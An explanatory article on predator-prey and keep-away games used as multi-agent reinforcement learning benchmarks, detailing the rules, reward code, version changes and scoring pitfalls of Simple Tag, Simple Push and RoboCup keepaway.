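# Predator-Prey and Keep-Away Games as Tests of Competitive Multi-Agent Learning: What the Standard Benchmarks Measure

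## What these games are and where they came from

Predator-prey and keep-away games are small simulated contests in which computer programs learn to chase, escape or defend a place. Researchers use them to compare training methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn in a shared environment. In a predator-prey game, predators try to touch or surround their prey. In a keep-away game, an attacker tries to reach a target while a defender tries to keep it away.

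The standard chasing game, Simple Tag, has three predators, one prey and two round obstacles on a flat surface. All the players start at random positions. The prey is faster than the predators, so a predator that only follows it falls behind. The predators do better when one of them drives the prey towards an obstacle, or towards the edge of the area, where it loses points for straying, while the others block its escape. Each touch earns the predators points and loses the prey points. By default, a touch does not end the game, and play stops after 25 time steps. Farama Foundation's *Simple Tag*, the manual page for the current code, lists these rules along with settings that change most of them.

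### The vocabulary

Each of the four players is an agent, a program that receives information and chooses what to do. At every time step, each agent receives an observation, which is a list of numbers. The prey gets 14 numbers, which give its own velocity and position and the relative positions of the obstacles and predators. A predator gets 16 because it also observes the prey's velocity. Each agent then picks an action: do nothing, or push left, right, down or up. The simulator moves the agents and gives each one a reward, a number that may be negative.

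A policy is the learned rule by which an agent turns what it observes into an action. An episode is one play of the game, from the random start to the 25th step, and an agent's return is the sum of its rewards over one episode. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to increase its average return.

The formal model behind all this is the Markov game. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, the paper that made the particle version of these games popular, use a form in which agents may see only part of the situation. For N agents it consists of:

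- a set S of states (in the chasing game, the positions and velocities of everything), with a probability distribution for the starting state;
- for each agent i, a set Aᵢ of actions and a set Oᵢ of observations that depend on the state;
- a transition function T, which gives the next state from the current state and the actions of all N agents;
- for each agent i, a reward function rᵢ.

Agent i tries to maximise the expected value of Rᵢ = Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(t), where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. With γ = 1, Rᵢ is the plain sum of rewards.

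In this definition, T takes every agent's actions as input, so an agent's return depends on all the policies in the game and cannot be attributed to its own policy alone. This causes most of the difficulties in reading benchmark results.

Games can be classified by how the agents' rewards relate. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain always equals the other side's loss. In a cooperative game, all the agents work toward a common result. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021), which classifies games this way, calls a game "mixed" if an agent cooperates with some players and competes with others. The chasing game is mixed in this sense because the predators have to work together against the prey. It is not exactly zero-sum, because no other agent gains what the prey loses when it is penalized for leaving the area. Farama Foundation's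 *MPE*, the overview page for the whole family of games, similarly notes that the adversarial games do not always oppose the two sides "in a perfectly zero-sum manner".

A best response is the policy that earns the most against a given fixed opponent. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which every policy is a best response to the others, so no agent gains by changing its policy alone. A best response to one opponent need not be part of an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to a player who always chooses rock is to always choose paper, which wins every round against that player but loses every round to one who always chooses scissors.

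In 1994 Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, took up a remedy from game theory for two-player zero-sum games: judge each policy against the opponent that makes it look worst, and prefer the policy whose worst case is best. For a game of a single round this means solving

V = max over π of [ min over o of Σₐ π(a) R(a, o) ],

where π(a) is the probability of choosing action a, o is the opponent's action and R is the payoff. In rock-paper-scissors the solution is to play each action one third of the time. This guarantees an average of zero against anybody, and it never exploits the player who always chooses rock. A policy can thus be optimal in Littman's sense and still earn less than a cruder one against a weak opponent.

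Self-play means training a policy against copies or earlier versions of itself. In a symmetrical game, one policy can play both sides. Predators and prey have different roles, so predator-prey games usually train separate policies for each role at the same time, as co-trained opponents.

### From missiles to particles

The mathematics of pursuit began as military research. Rufus Isaacs joined the RAND Corporation in 1948, when it was working largely on problems for the US Air Force, and he and his colleagues tried to find a rule by which a missile should chase an aircraft. For every scheme they proposed, somebody could name a manoeuvre that defeated it. *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, a biography in the online MacTutor history of mathematics archive, draws on Isaacs's own writing to explain that the solution was to recognise that the question of optimal pursuit was "unanswerable" without the question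 of optimal evasion. The best way for each side to move depends on how the other moves.

Isaacs's first paper on the subject, *Games of Pursuit*, dates from November 1951, according to Breitner (2003), in *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*. In one of its games, a car tries to run down a pedestrian in a large empty parking lot. In another, a police car chases a fugitive on foot through a grid of streets. The car is twice as fast but may not turn left or make a U-turn. In both games the pursuer is faster but less agile, much as the prey in the particle game is faster but outnumbered. Colleagues told Isaacs that the work was too hard or not rigorous, and a journal rejected the paper. Isaacs (1954), in *Differential Games II*, a RAND memorandum, worked on the formal definition of a differential game, in which the players steer a system whose motion follows differential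 equations. His book on differential games came out in 1965.

In the preface to *Differential Games*, extracted in MacTutor's *Reviews of Isaacs' Differential Games*, Isaacs observes that an ordinary control problem becomes a game when an opposing player enters. He adds that the methods for games apply to control problems when one player is removed. A pursuit problem with a fixed evader is a one-player problem, though it may still be hard.

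The artificial intelligence researchers who took up pursuit in the 1980s mostly worked on the one-sided kind. *On Optimal Cooperation of Knowledge Sources* (Benda, Jagannathan and Dodhiawala, 1986), a Boeing technical report, introduced a chase on a grid. *Multiagent Systems* (Stone and Veloso, 2000), a survey that uses this chase as its running example, describes the usual form, in which four predators try to surround one prey so that it cannot move. In the original version and most later ones, the prey moves at random and sometimes stays put to imitate a slower animal. Stone and Veloso point out that such a prey is not really an agent but part of the environment. The predators' score measures how well they coordinate.

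Even when the grid game was used to test coordination, the results depended on its details. In 1992 Richard Korf proposed a simple approach in which each predator is attracted to the prey and repelled by the other predators. This worked so well that Korf thought explicit cooperation was rarely necessary. Stone and Veloso report that Thomas Haynes and Sandip Sen later found versions of the game in which Korf's rules fail. Stone and Veloso's list of features an experimenter can vary includes the definition of capture, the size and shape of the world, what the predators can see, and whether the players move at the same time or in turn.

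Researchers began applying learning to the grid game in the early 1990s. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tan (1993) compared ways for hunters to cooperate as they learned to catch prey that moved at random and never adapted. The hunters used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-term reward of each action in each situation, and were scored by the average number of steps to a capture. Hunters that shared their policies or experiences learned faster than hunters that learned alone but ended up no better. Sharing what they saw hindered training when their field of vision was short.

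Littman's paper, a year later, put the second player back. Littman's 2019 *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* describes it as the work that brought Markov games from game theory to the AI community. The work started from a kind of video game called "sumo" that Littman's mentor David Ackley had designed. Other researchers in the 1990s evolved small robots as predators and prey, with both sides changing over the generations. In the following decade, simulated soccer supplied a keepaway task in which one team tries to keep the ball while another tries to take it.

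The standard games date from 2017. Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel had built a simple two-dimensional world of moving discs to study how agents develop language. Lowe and colleagues, including Mordatch and Abbeel, adapted it and released a set of games, among them a chase and a keep-away. In the keep-away, the defenders have to infer from the attackers' movements which landmark is the target. The Farama Foundation took over the code, fixed some of it and has since moved it into a package called MPE2. In the chase, "adversary" means the prey in the paper but a predator in the code.

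### Why researchers like small games

One reason is that these games take little compute. An episode lasts 25 steps, an observation is a handful of numbers, and Lowe and colleagues mostly used networks with two layers of 64 units. Their learning curves for a related game cover 25,000 episodes, or 625,000 time steps. Researchers can therefore train the same method many times and change one condition at a time. *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Atif, Haji and colleagues, 2026) uses an even smaller setup, a predator-prey grid in which a table of values replaces the neural network, and varies the agents' speed and stamina. In that grid, learning that pooled all agents' information had no consistent advantage over independent learning and often did worse. Lowe and colleagues had found the reverse in the particle world. The learners and the games differ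 too much for either result to refute the other, but generalizing from only one of them would be a mistake.

Researchers can also see at a glance whether predators are cornering their prey or trailing behind it, which is much harder in a game with hundreds of units. OpenAI's *Learning to cooperate, compete, and communicate* (2017), the announcement of the particle games, shows four predators that learned to gang up on one of two prey. The prey learned to split up, and while the predators chased one, the other headed for a patch of water.

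OpenAI argues that a competitive game supplies its own curriculum, because the opponents set the difficulty, and an agent that plays against clones of itself always faces an equal. This fits the chasing game only loosely, since predators and prey have different bodies and tasks, and one side can easily become too strong for the other to learn much. OpenAI also holds that such games have no stable equilibrium, so there is always pressure to improve. This is too strong as a general claim, though more plausible as a description of what tends to happen in training. Littman notes that optimal policies exist for every two-player zero-sum game of the kind the 1994 paper treats, and a cleverer opponent cannot exploit an agent that has found one.

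### What a higher score might mean

Competitive benchmarks are attractive because they seem to show which policy competes better. The question for any published result is therefore what a researcher can conclude about competition when one policy scores higher than another.

The best-known result from Lowe and colleagues' 2017 paper compares MADDPG, their new method, with DDPG, an older one that trains each agent separately. MADDPG uses a centralised critic, a value estimator that receives the observations and actions of all agents, but only during training. MADDPG predators made 16.1 collisions per episode against DDPG prey, while DDPG predators made 10.3 against MADDPG prey. MADDPG is probably better, but both the predators and the prey changed between the two measurements, so these two figures alone don't show whether it produces better predators, better prey or both.

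Littman had already run into a deeper form of the problem with a two-player soccer game on a four-by-five grid. Littman trained two policies with minimax-Q, his worst-case method, and two with ordinary Q-learning. In each pair, one policy trained against a player that moved at random and the other against a second learner of the same design. All four then played against the random player and a hand-written one with simple rules for scoring and blocking. Finally, Littman froze each policy and trained a new challenger to beat it. The table gives the share of completed games that each policy won.

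| Policy | Against the random player | Against the hand-written player | Against its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random play | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, trained against another learner | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, trained against random play | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0.0% |
| Q-learning, trained against another learner | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0.0% |

All four policies did about equally well against the random player. The last policy did much better than the others against the hand-written player, but Littman found that it had learned, by luck, a defence that was perfect against that one opponent. It never won a game against a trained challenger. This failure is partly specific to the soccer game, where every predictable attack has a perfect defence and ordinary Q-learning produces only predictable policies, so we should not expect win rates of zero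 in a chase. But the ranking of the policies also changed with the opponent, and a researcher who had stopped after the second test would have picked the last policy as the best.

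## The chasing game: its rules and what the score counts

A score in Simple Tag depends on the game's reward rules as well as on the opponent. The manual page gives only an outline of those rules. The details are in the game's source code, which the Farama Foundation publishes, and in the physics engine the game runs on.

### Bodies, speeds and time steps

The players and obstacles are discs. The playing area runs from −1 to 1 in each direction, and sizes and speeds use the same units.

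| | Predators | Prey | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Radius | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Top speed | 1.0 | 1.3 | fixed in place |
| Acceleration | 3.0 | 4.0 | none |
| Starting coordinates | random, −1 to 1 | random, −1 to 1 | random, −0.9 to 0.9 |

The speed ratio, the predator's top speed divided by the prey's, is about 0.77. A predator touches the prey when their centres are less than 0.125 apart, the sum of their radii. With these starting positions, a predator is already touching the prey at the start of about one episode in thirty.

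Each time step covers 0.1 units of simulated time. OpenAI's *Multi-Agent Particle Environment* (2018), the original code for these games, carries out a step in this order:

1. Each agent's action becomes an acceleration in the chosen direction.
2. Any two overlapping bodies push each other apart, with a force of about 100 times the depth of the overlap.
3. Each agent loses a quarter of its velocity to friction and gains 0.1 times its total acceleration.
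4. If an agent now exceeds its top speed, the engine scales its velocity down to the limit.
5. Each agent moves by 0.1 times its velocity.
6. The code works out observations and rewards from the new positions.

A predator that pushes steadily in one direction from rest reaches top speed on the seventh step, and the prey does so on the sixth, which is about a quarter of the 25-step episode. Over the whole episode, a predator can cover about 2.3 units, slightly more than the width of the area, so there is time for little more than one good chase.

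When two bodies overlap by 0.02, the repelling force pushes them apart, changing each one's velocity by 0.2 in a single step. A touch in open space therefore tends to be short. It lasts longer when the predator keeps pressing and an obstacle or a second predator blocks the prey's escape.

### What each player observes

In the released code, each agent observes its own velocity, but it observes another agent's velocity only if that agent is prey. Lowe and colleagues, however, describe the agents as observing each other's relative positions and velocities.

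The prey therefore knows the predators' positions but not their velocities, and the same is true of what the predators know about each other. A policy with memory can work out the velocities by comparing successive positions, but the policies that Lowe and colleagues trained had no memory. If a method with memory beats one without it in this game, part of its advantage may come from inferring velocities, which has little to do with competition.

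### The reward code

The code has separate reward functions for predators and prey. The predators' function returns 10 times the number of overlapping predator-prey pairs among all predators and prey. Every predator therefore receives 10 for every contact frame, meaning one time step in which one predator overlaps one prey, no matter which predator makes the contact. The prey's function subtracts 10 for each predator that overlaps the prey, then subtracts a penalty if the prey is near or beyond the edge of the area.

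If C is the number of contact frames in an episode and B is the total edge penalty, the returns in the standard game are:

- each predator: 10C
- the three predators together: 30C
- the prey: −10C − B

Suppose one predator overlaps the prey for four frames and the prey stays well inside the area. Each predator gets 40, including the two that never touched the prey. The team total is 120, and the prey gets −40. The returns add up to 80, so the game is not zero-sum.

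This mismatch has little effect on play, because multiplying a player's rewards by a positive constant does not change which policy earns that player the most. The three predators always receive identical rewards, so they can count as a single player who earns 10C while the prey loses 10C. That part of the game is therefore zero-sum for strategic purposes. The edge penalty is the only exception, because no predator gains from it.

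The mismatch matters when comparing scores across papers. A predator score of 40 in one paper and 120 in another may come from the same play, if one paper reports the return per predator and the other adds up the returns of all three. The summed score also grows with the size of the team.

Published descriptions vary in how clearly they explain the reward. The manual gives predators "+10 for each collision", which could be read to mean that only the predator making contact is rewarded. *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (2026) notes that the reward is global, and *Learning from Multiple Independent Advisors in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that the prey stays in the game after a touch. *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2018), which modified the game, describes a fixed reward for all predators when any one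 of them makes contact. In the standard code, the amount depends on the number of contacts, so if two predators touch the prey in the same step, every predator gets 20.

Because the predators share a reward, a predator that stands still can have the same return as the one that does all the catching. Returns therefore cannot show whether each of the three predators learned anything useful.

Both reward functions also contain an optional distance term, which is off by default. With it on, the prey gains 0.1 times its distance from each predator, and every predator loses 0.1 times the sum of all predators' distances to their nearest prey. This can help learners that rarely touch the prey early in training, but returns calculated with it reflect distance as well as contacts.

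### What it costs the prey to leave

No wall surrounds the area. The edge penalty exists to stop the prey from running away forever, and it depends on how far each of the prey's two coordinates is from the centre. For a coordinate of size x, the penalty per step is:

- 0, if x is below 0.9
- 10(x − 0.9), if x is between 0.9 and 1.0
- e^(2x − 2), up to a maximum of 10, if x is 1.0 or more

The code adds the penalties for the two coordinates, so being out past a corner costs more than being out past one side.

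Just beyond the edge, the penalty for being outside is small compared with the penalty for a touch. A prey that stays at coordinate 1.2 loses about 1.49 points per step, or about 37 over a whole episode. Six or seven steps there lose it about as much as one frame of contact. If the predators would otherwise touch it more often than once every six or seven steps, it scores better by leaving, provided they don't follow.

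Predators can follow the prey beyond the edge, since they are not penalised for leaving and the episode continues. But there are usually no obstacles out there, which favours the faster player. If the prey keeps running straight out at top speed, it loses about 31 points in total over the first eight steps beyond the edge and 10 points on every step after that, the same as for a contact. Hovering just outside carries a smaller penalty. The prey has more reason to do this if three predators can trap it inside, which depends on the players' speeds and the space available.

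A prey that spends the episode outside the boundary without being touched gets almost the same return as one that stays inside and is touched in four frames. Experimenters who want to measure how well a prey evades should therefore report the edge penalty separately.

### Contact frames, catches and time

The return also hides how contacts are spread over an episode. These four invented episodes show the difference.

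| Episode | Return of each predator | Return of the prey | Contact frames | Separate touches | First touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One predator overlaps the prey from step 10 to step 13 | 40 | −40 | 4 | 1 | step 10 |
| One predator taps the prey at steps 3, 9, 15 and 21 | 40 | −40 | 4 | 4 | step 3 |
| Two predators overlap the prey together at steps 20 and 21 | 40 | −40 | 4 | 2 | step 20 |
| The prey stays at coordinate 1.2 and nobody touches it | 0 | −37 | 0 | 0 | none |

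A contact that lasts four steps scores the same as four separate one-step catches. Averaging over episodes makes the problem worse. A team that holds the prey for 20 steps in one episode out of five and never touches it in the others averages four contact steps per episode, the same as a team that makes four one-step catches in every episode. The two have the same average return, though most people would call the second team the better hunters.

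MPE2's *Release Notes* (2026) explain that version 1.0.0 added benchmark data because rewards in these games "do not state how effective the policy is". Users can now turn on extra output at each step, such as the number of prey caught. OpenAI's earlier code already had a function that gave, for each predator at each step, the number of prey it was overlapping. Unlike the reward, this count covers only the predator's own contacts, so it shows which predator made the catch. Adding it up over predators and steps gives the contact frames. Lowe and colleagues reported collisions per episode instead of returns, and if they used this function, their figures are contact frames, not separate catches.

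Two other measures are closer to the ordinary meaning of catching. The share of episodes with at least one catch does not rise when predators stay in contact with the prey. The average time to the first catch measures speed, but it depends on how episodes without a catch are counted. Suppose team A catches the prey in 30% of episodes, on average at step 5, because it succeeds only when the prey starts nearby. Team B does equally well in those episodes and also catches the prey in another 60%, on average at step 14. If only successful episodes count, A averages 5 steps and B averages 11, so the weaker team looks more than twice as fast. If every failure counts as 25 steps, the length of the episode, A averages 19 and B about 12.

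*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies a learned chase between simulated drones, identifies this bias and handles it the same way, recording the full 10 seconds whenever an episode ends in a crash or a timeout. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same rule. *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit Using Predictive Spatio-Temporal Observation via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages capture time over successful episodes only, but it also reports the success rate, so a reader can see when two methods succeed in different numbers of episodes. Even the corrected average depends on the length of the episode, so results from games of different lengths are not comparable.

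Both papers on intercepting a target report an "evade rate", but they define it differently. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* includes episodes in which the pursuer crashes in this rate, while the drone-net paper counts crashes separately.

Some games avoid the confusion between contact and capture. One is *Aquarium* (2024), another predator-prey framework, which makes prey reappear after a capture and reports captures per episode alongside total reward. Simple Tag has no capture event, so the experimenter has to define a catch. Counting each unbroken contact as one catch is reasonable, though a predator that bounces off the prey and touches it again two steps later would then score two catches.

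Contact frames are the right measure of how well a method optimises the reward it was given, because the predators' reward counts them. A team that learns to hold the prey for 20 steps is doing what its training rewarded, and scoring it by the share of episodes with a catch would test a different objective. But a claim about catching prey needs that share as well.

### Two meanings of "adversary"

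The code names the predators adversary_0, adversary_1 and adversary_2 and the prey agent_0, but in the 2017 paper the prey is "the faster adversary" that cooperating agents chase. Later papers still use both conventions. *QSIM* (2026) calls the prey the adversary, while *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* follows the code.

A result reported as "the adversary's return" can refer to either side. The sign usually shows which, because under the default rewards a predator's return is never negative and the prey's is never positive. If a paper reports only contact counts, the prey is the side it describes as faster.

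### Different games with the same cast

*Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same three predators, one prey and two obstacles as Simple Tag, but with different rewards. The prey gains 1 when exactly one predator touches it and loses 1 when several do so at once. The predators gain only from touching it together, whereas in Simple Tag a lone predator's touch earns every predator 10. The prey sees predators and obstacles only within a distance of 0.5, and episodes last 100 steps.

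*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) describes its "MPE-tag" as fully cooperative. The predators share a bonus for captures and another reward that guides them between captures. *Learning from Multiple Independent Advisors in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* keeps the standard rewards but uses eight predators, eight prey and five obstacles. Even the video that accompanied the 2017 paper shows a different game, simple_world_comm, which has four predators, two prey, food, and forests to hide in, and a contact is worth 5. Scores from these games are not on the same scale as standard Simple Tag scores.

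### From OpenAI's code to MPE2

OpenAI has archived its version and recommends the maintained one except when comparing with results from the old code. The exception is needed because the physics changed. The maintained version was first part of PettingZoo, the Farama Foundation's library of multi-agent games. According to PettingZoo's *Release Notes* (2026), version 1.23.0, from May 2023, made all the particle games update position before velocity, to match the original paper. OpenAI's released code updated velocity first, as the list of steps above shows. PettingZoo's manual lists the game as simple_tag_v2 before the change and simple_tag_v3 after it.

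The new order delays the effect of every action by one step. Because all the players start at rest, nobody moves in the first step, and a predator that starts on top of the prey always earns a reward for it. Predators that do nothing therefore register a catch in about one episode in thirty. The force that separates two overlapping bodies also acts a step later, so a touch can last one step longer and earn another reward of 10. The effect on average scores depends on the policies, so it is safest to rerun the older method in the new version. Other copies of the engine may not have changed, and the one in the OpenRL software package still updates velocity first.

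OpenAI's code uses continuous actions by default, according to the Farama Foundation, while the maintained games use the five discrete ones. Continuous actions let an agent push along both axes at once, and so accelerate harder diagonally. PettingZoo 1.24.3, released in January 2024, corrected continuous actions that had moved agents in the opposite direction from the discrete ones. A policy trained from scratch can learn either convention, but one saved before the correction would steer the wrong way after it.

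In April 2026 PettingZoo 1.26.0 removed the particle games, which are now available only in MPE2, and the old import produces an error. PettingZoo's guide *MPE (moved to MPE2)* explains that the games kept their names and version numbers and that most programs need only a new import line. The move itself is no reason to distrust a comparison between recent PettingZoo scores and MPE2 scores with default settings. Comparisons are less reliable when the settings are unknown, because MPE2 1.0.0, released the same month, added new options, and a game with any of them switched on is still called simple_tag_v3.

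A curriculum setting trains predators against a prey that speeds up in three stages, at 50%, 75% and 100% of its normal top speed and acceleration, which gives top speeds of 0.65, 0.975 and 1.3. In the first two stages the prey is slower than the predators, so a single predator can catch it in the open and teamwork is largely unnecessary. Only scores from the last stage are comparable with scores from the ordinary game, so an experimenter has to check that the evaluation used that stage.

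**Limited observation.** Another setting lets each agent observe only its nearest neighbours. Farama Foundation's manual specifies that distance alone decides which agents count as nearest, so with a limit of one, a predator whose closest neighbour is a teammate doesn't see the prey. Scores under this setting come from a different game, usually a harder one for the predators, although the prey also loses information.

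An episode can now end as soon as predators are touching every prey at the same time. With one prey, that is the first touch, so an episode has at most three contact frames and each predator's return is at most 30. These numbers are not comparable with those from full-length episodes. The share of episodes with a catch and the time to the first catch are defined as before. But training this way gives predators no incentive to learn to hold the prey, so even these two measures compare policies that learned different tasks.

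A fourth change affects how the game is drawn. MPE2 1.1.1, from September 2026, switched on "dynamic rescaling" by default, which the manual describes as rescaling the size of agents and landmarks. pandyah5 (2024) explains in *Added radius rescaling to simple env*, the proposal that introduced the option, that it adjusts the drawn size of the discs when the picture zooms in or out. Sizes in the physics stay the same, and so do scores, unless a policy learns from the rendered pictures instead of the usual list of numbers.

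## Keep-away and hidden-target games: rules and scores

Two unrelated games share the name "keep-away". In one, a team of simulated footballers tries to keep the ball from its opponents, and the score is how long it succeeds. In the other, which is closely related to Simple Tag, a defender tries to keep an attacker away from a target, and the score depends on distances. A method that does well in one may do badly in the other. In a third game, physical deception, one side also cannot identify the target, but the players cannot touch each other.

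### Soccer keepaway

*Reinforcement Learning for RoboCup Soccer Keepaway* (Stone, Sutton and Kuhlmann, 2005) uses the simulator from the RoboCup robot football competition. In the basic version, three "keepers" start with the ball in a 20-metre square, and two "takers" start together in one corner. An episode ends when the takers win the ball or the ball leaves the square. The simulator advances in steps of 100 milliseconds, and a keeper's reward for each decision is the number of steps until its next one. Keepers therefore maximise their return by making the episode last as long as possible. The standard measure is the average length of possession in seconds.

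The keeper with the ball learns only whether to hold it or pass to one of its two teammates. Hand-written routines control everything else, including kicking, moving into open space and running after a loose ball. Each keeper learns separately, using 13 distances and angles, such as its distance to each taker.

After about 25 hours of simulated play with the simulator's noisy, narrow vision, the learned keepers held the ball for 9.6 to 11.1 seconds on average. Keepers that always held the ball lasted 4.9 seconds, and keepers that chose at random lasted 6.1. Keepers using a hand-written policy lasted 8.2 seconds, or 9.6 after a student tried about 30 settings of its two parameters. The learned keepers clearly outlasted those using the untuned policy, but did only slightly better, if at all, than those using the tuned one.

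Stone and colleagues then compared the tuned rule with learned policies on fields of other sizes. The table gives average possession in seconds. The learned figures are averages over six training runs.

| Field | Hand-written policy | Learned policies |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m × 30 m | 19.8 | 18.2 |
| 25 m × 25 m | 15.4 | 14.8 |
| 20 m × 20 m | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| 15 m × 15 m | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| 10 m × 10 m | 2.7 | 3.7 |

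Field size affects possession far more than the choice of policy does, and the best policy also depends on field size. Stone and colleagues suggest that the obvious solution on a large field is to wait until the takers are close, then pass to the teammate they have left open. On a small field, the hand-written keepers pass too often and lose the ball. The learned keepers hold it until the takers have nearly converged, then pass towards two teammates standing close together, so that one can reach the ball if the other misses it.

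Another experiment tested how much of the difficulty came from several keepers learning at once. A single keeper learning beside two trained teammates reached its best level much sooner than two or three keepers learning together, but the final policies were about equally good.

The takers in these experiments did not learn. They followed a hand-written rule, which sends both straight at the ball when there are only two of them. Stone and colleagues also tried learning takers, using the keepers' reward with its sign reversed, but they called the results only "moderately successful" and left training the two sides in turn for later work. *Learning RoboCup-Keepaway with Kernels* (2012) trains keepers against fixed takers. *Reinforcement Learning for the Soccer Dribbling Task* (2013) mentions a study by Iscen and Erogul in which the takers learned, and in *MARLeME* (2020) three learning takers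 play against four hand-coded keepers in a version of the game called Takeaway.

In all these versions one side stays fixed, so possession time measures how well the keepers do against one particular set of takers. Keepers that hold the ball for 10 seconds against two takers that both charge it might lose it much sooner if one taker covered the pass instead.

Possession times from different software are also hard to compare. Another group had trained three keepers against two takers with the same high-level choices and the same measure, but Stone and colleagues considered the two sets of results difficult to compare because that group had written its own kicking and running routines. In *Keepaway Soccer*, Stone, Kuhlmann and colleagues later released tools that let researchers use the game without knowing the simulator.

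### Simple Push

Lowe and colleagues' keep-away game, named simple_push in the code, has one attacker (agent_0) and one defender (adversary_0). At the start of each 25-step episode, the code places the players and landmarks at random and picks one landmark as the target.

Farama Foundation's *Simple Push*, the current manual page, and OpenAI's original list of games both describe a game with one landmark, but Farama Foundation's *Source code for pettingzoo.mpe.simple_push.simple_push* creates two. The observation sizes in the manual, 8 numbers for the defender and 19 for the attacker, match the two-landmark version. With one landmark they would be 6 and 14.

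The number of landmarks matters because the attacker knows which one is the target and the defender does not. With a single landmark, the defender would have nothing to work out. A researcher who rewrote the game from the manual's description would test only blocking, whereas the released game also requires the defender to infer the target from the attacker's actions.

The defender observes its own velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and the attacker, but not the attacker's velocity. It needs memory to tell which way the attacker is heading, so methods with memory have the same advantage as in Simple Tag.

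The two players have the same size, mass and strength. Each has a radius of 0.05, so they touch when their centres are less than 0.1 apart, and both can move over the landmarks. The game sets no top speed, but with OpenAI's default force and friction, a player that keeps pushing in one direction approaches a speed of 2.0, or 0.2 units per step. The limits in Simple Tag are 1.0 and 1.3.

An attacker moving at nearly 2.0 can pass through a stationary defender, because one step of overlap reduces its speed by at most about half and the next step carries it to the other side. The defender has a better chance of blocking the attacker once it slows down to stop at the target.

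### How the defender earns its reward

Let d_A be the attacker's distance from the target and d_D the defender's. At every step:

- the attacker's reward is −d_A
- the defender's reward is d_A − d_D

Suppose the attacker stays 0.4 from the target while the defender walks from 1.1 away to 0.1 away. The attacker's reward stays at −0.4 per step. The defender's rises by 1, from −0.7 to +0.3, because it moved closer to the target, even though it did not hinder the attacker.

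The two rewards add up to −d_D, so the game is not zero-sum. That hardly mattered in Simple Tag, but here it changes which defender looks best, as in this example of two hypothetical defenders, with distances averaged over an episode.

| | Attacker's distance | Defender's distance | Attacker's return | Defender's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender X waits at the target | 0.30 | 0.10 | −7.5 | +5.0 |
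| Defender Y holds the attacker off further out | 0.50 | 0.45 | −12.5 | +1.25 |

X has four times Y's return, but Y keeps the attacker further from the target.

Contact also limits the defender's reward, because the difference between the two players' distances from the target can never exceed the distance between the players. When they touch, that distance is below 0.1, so the defender earns less than 0.1 in that step, however far from the target it holds the attacker. To earn more, the defender must be near the target with the attacker some way off. Pushing the attacker away can help, but the larger reward comes only after the players have separated.

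A defender gains more by identifying the target. Two random landmarks are about 1.04 apart on average, so a defender that picks one at random and stands on it will be right half the time and average 0.52 from the target. Standing halfway between the landmarks gives the same average. A defender that knows the target can stand on it and gain about 0.52 per step over either strategy, if the attacker's behaviour stays the same. The defender's return therefore mostly reflects how quickly it identifies and reaches the target.

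The attacker's return is the better measure of blocking because it depends only on the attacker's distance from the target. It needs a baseline, such as the same attacker's return from the same starting positions against a defender that stays out of the way. When Lowe and colleagues used keep-away to test whether training several policies per player helps, they measured the number of frames the defender spent at the target. X would beat Y by that measure too.

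### How much the random start contributes

The players and the landmarks start at random points in a square 2 units wide. The average distance between two such points is about 1.04, with a standard deviation of about 0.50. The distance is less than 1 in roughly 48% of cases, although the Farama Foundation advises users that things typically start about 1 to 2 units apart.

Because the rewards are distances, the starting positions directly affect the returns. If neither player moves, the attacker's return averages −26, with a standard deviation of about 12 points across episodes that reflects no difference in skill. The table compares the return of an attacker that stands still with the best possible return for one that runs to the target unopposed, using the default force and the one-step delay in the maintained version of the engine.

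| Attacker's starting distance | Return if it stands still | Best possible return with no defender |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −7.5 | −0.8 |
| 1.04 | −26.0 | −5.4 |
| 2.0 | −50.0 | −15.9 |

The last column assumes that the target lies straight along one axis and that the attacker can stop instantly, so real attackers do worse. Even so, an attacker that starts 2 units away and plays perfectly gets a lower return than one that starts 0.3 units away and never moves. If two policies each play only a few episodes from different starts, the starting positions alone could produce a gap of two or three points between them. Giving both policies the same list of starting positions removes most of this noise without requiring extra episodes.

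The starting positions also determine how much the defender has to infer. In about one episode in six, the two landmarks are less than 0.5 apart, so a defender that goes to the wrong one loses little. An experimenter who wants to measure inference should report results by the distance between the landmarks, or at least check that a better average does not come mainly from layouts where they are close together.

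### Physical deception

The game called physical deception in the 2017 paper and simple_adversary in the code has no blocking. A team of agents knows which landmark is the target. A single opponent, called the adversary in the code and the seeker in this section, tries to reach the target without knowing which landmark it is. By default there are two team members and two landmarks, and the number of landmarks always equals the number of team members.

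Farama Foundation's *Source code for pettingzoo.mpe.simple_adversary.simple_adversary* switches off collisions, so the players pass through each other. Each team member's reward is the seeker's distance from the target minus the nearest team member's distance from it. The seeker's reward is the negative of its own distance from the target. If the nearest team member is 0.05 from the target and the seeker is 0.6 from it, each team member gets +0.55 and the seeker gets −0.6.

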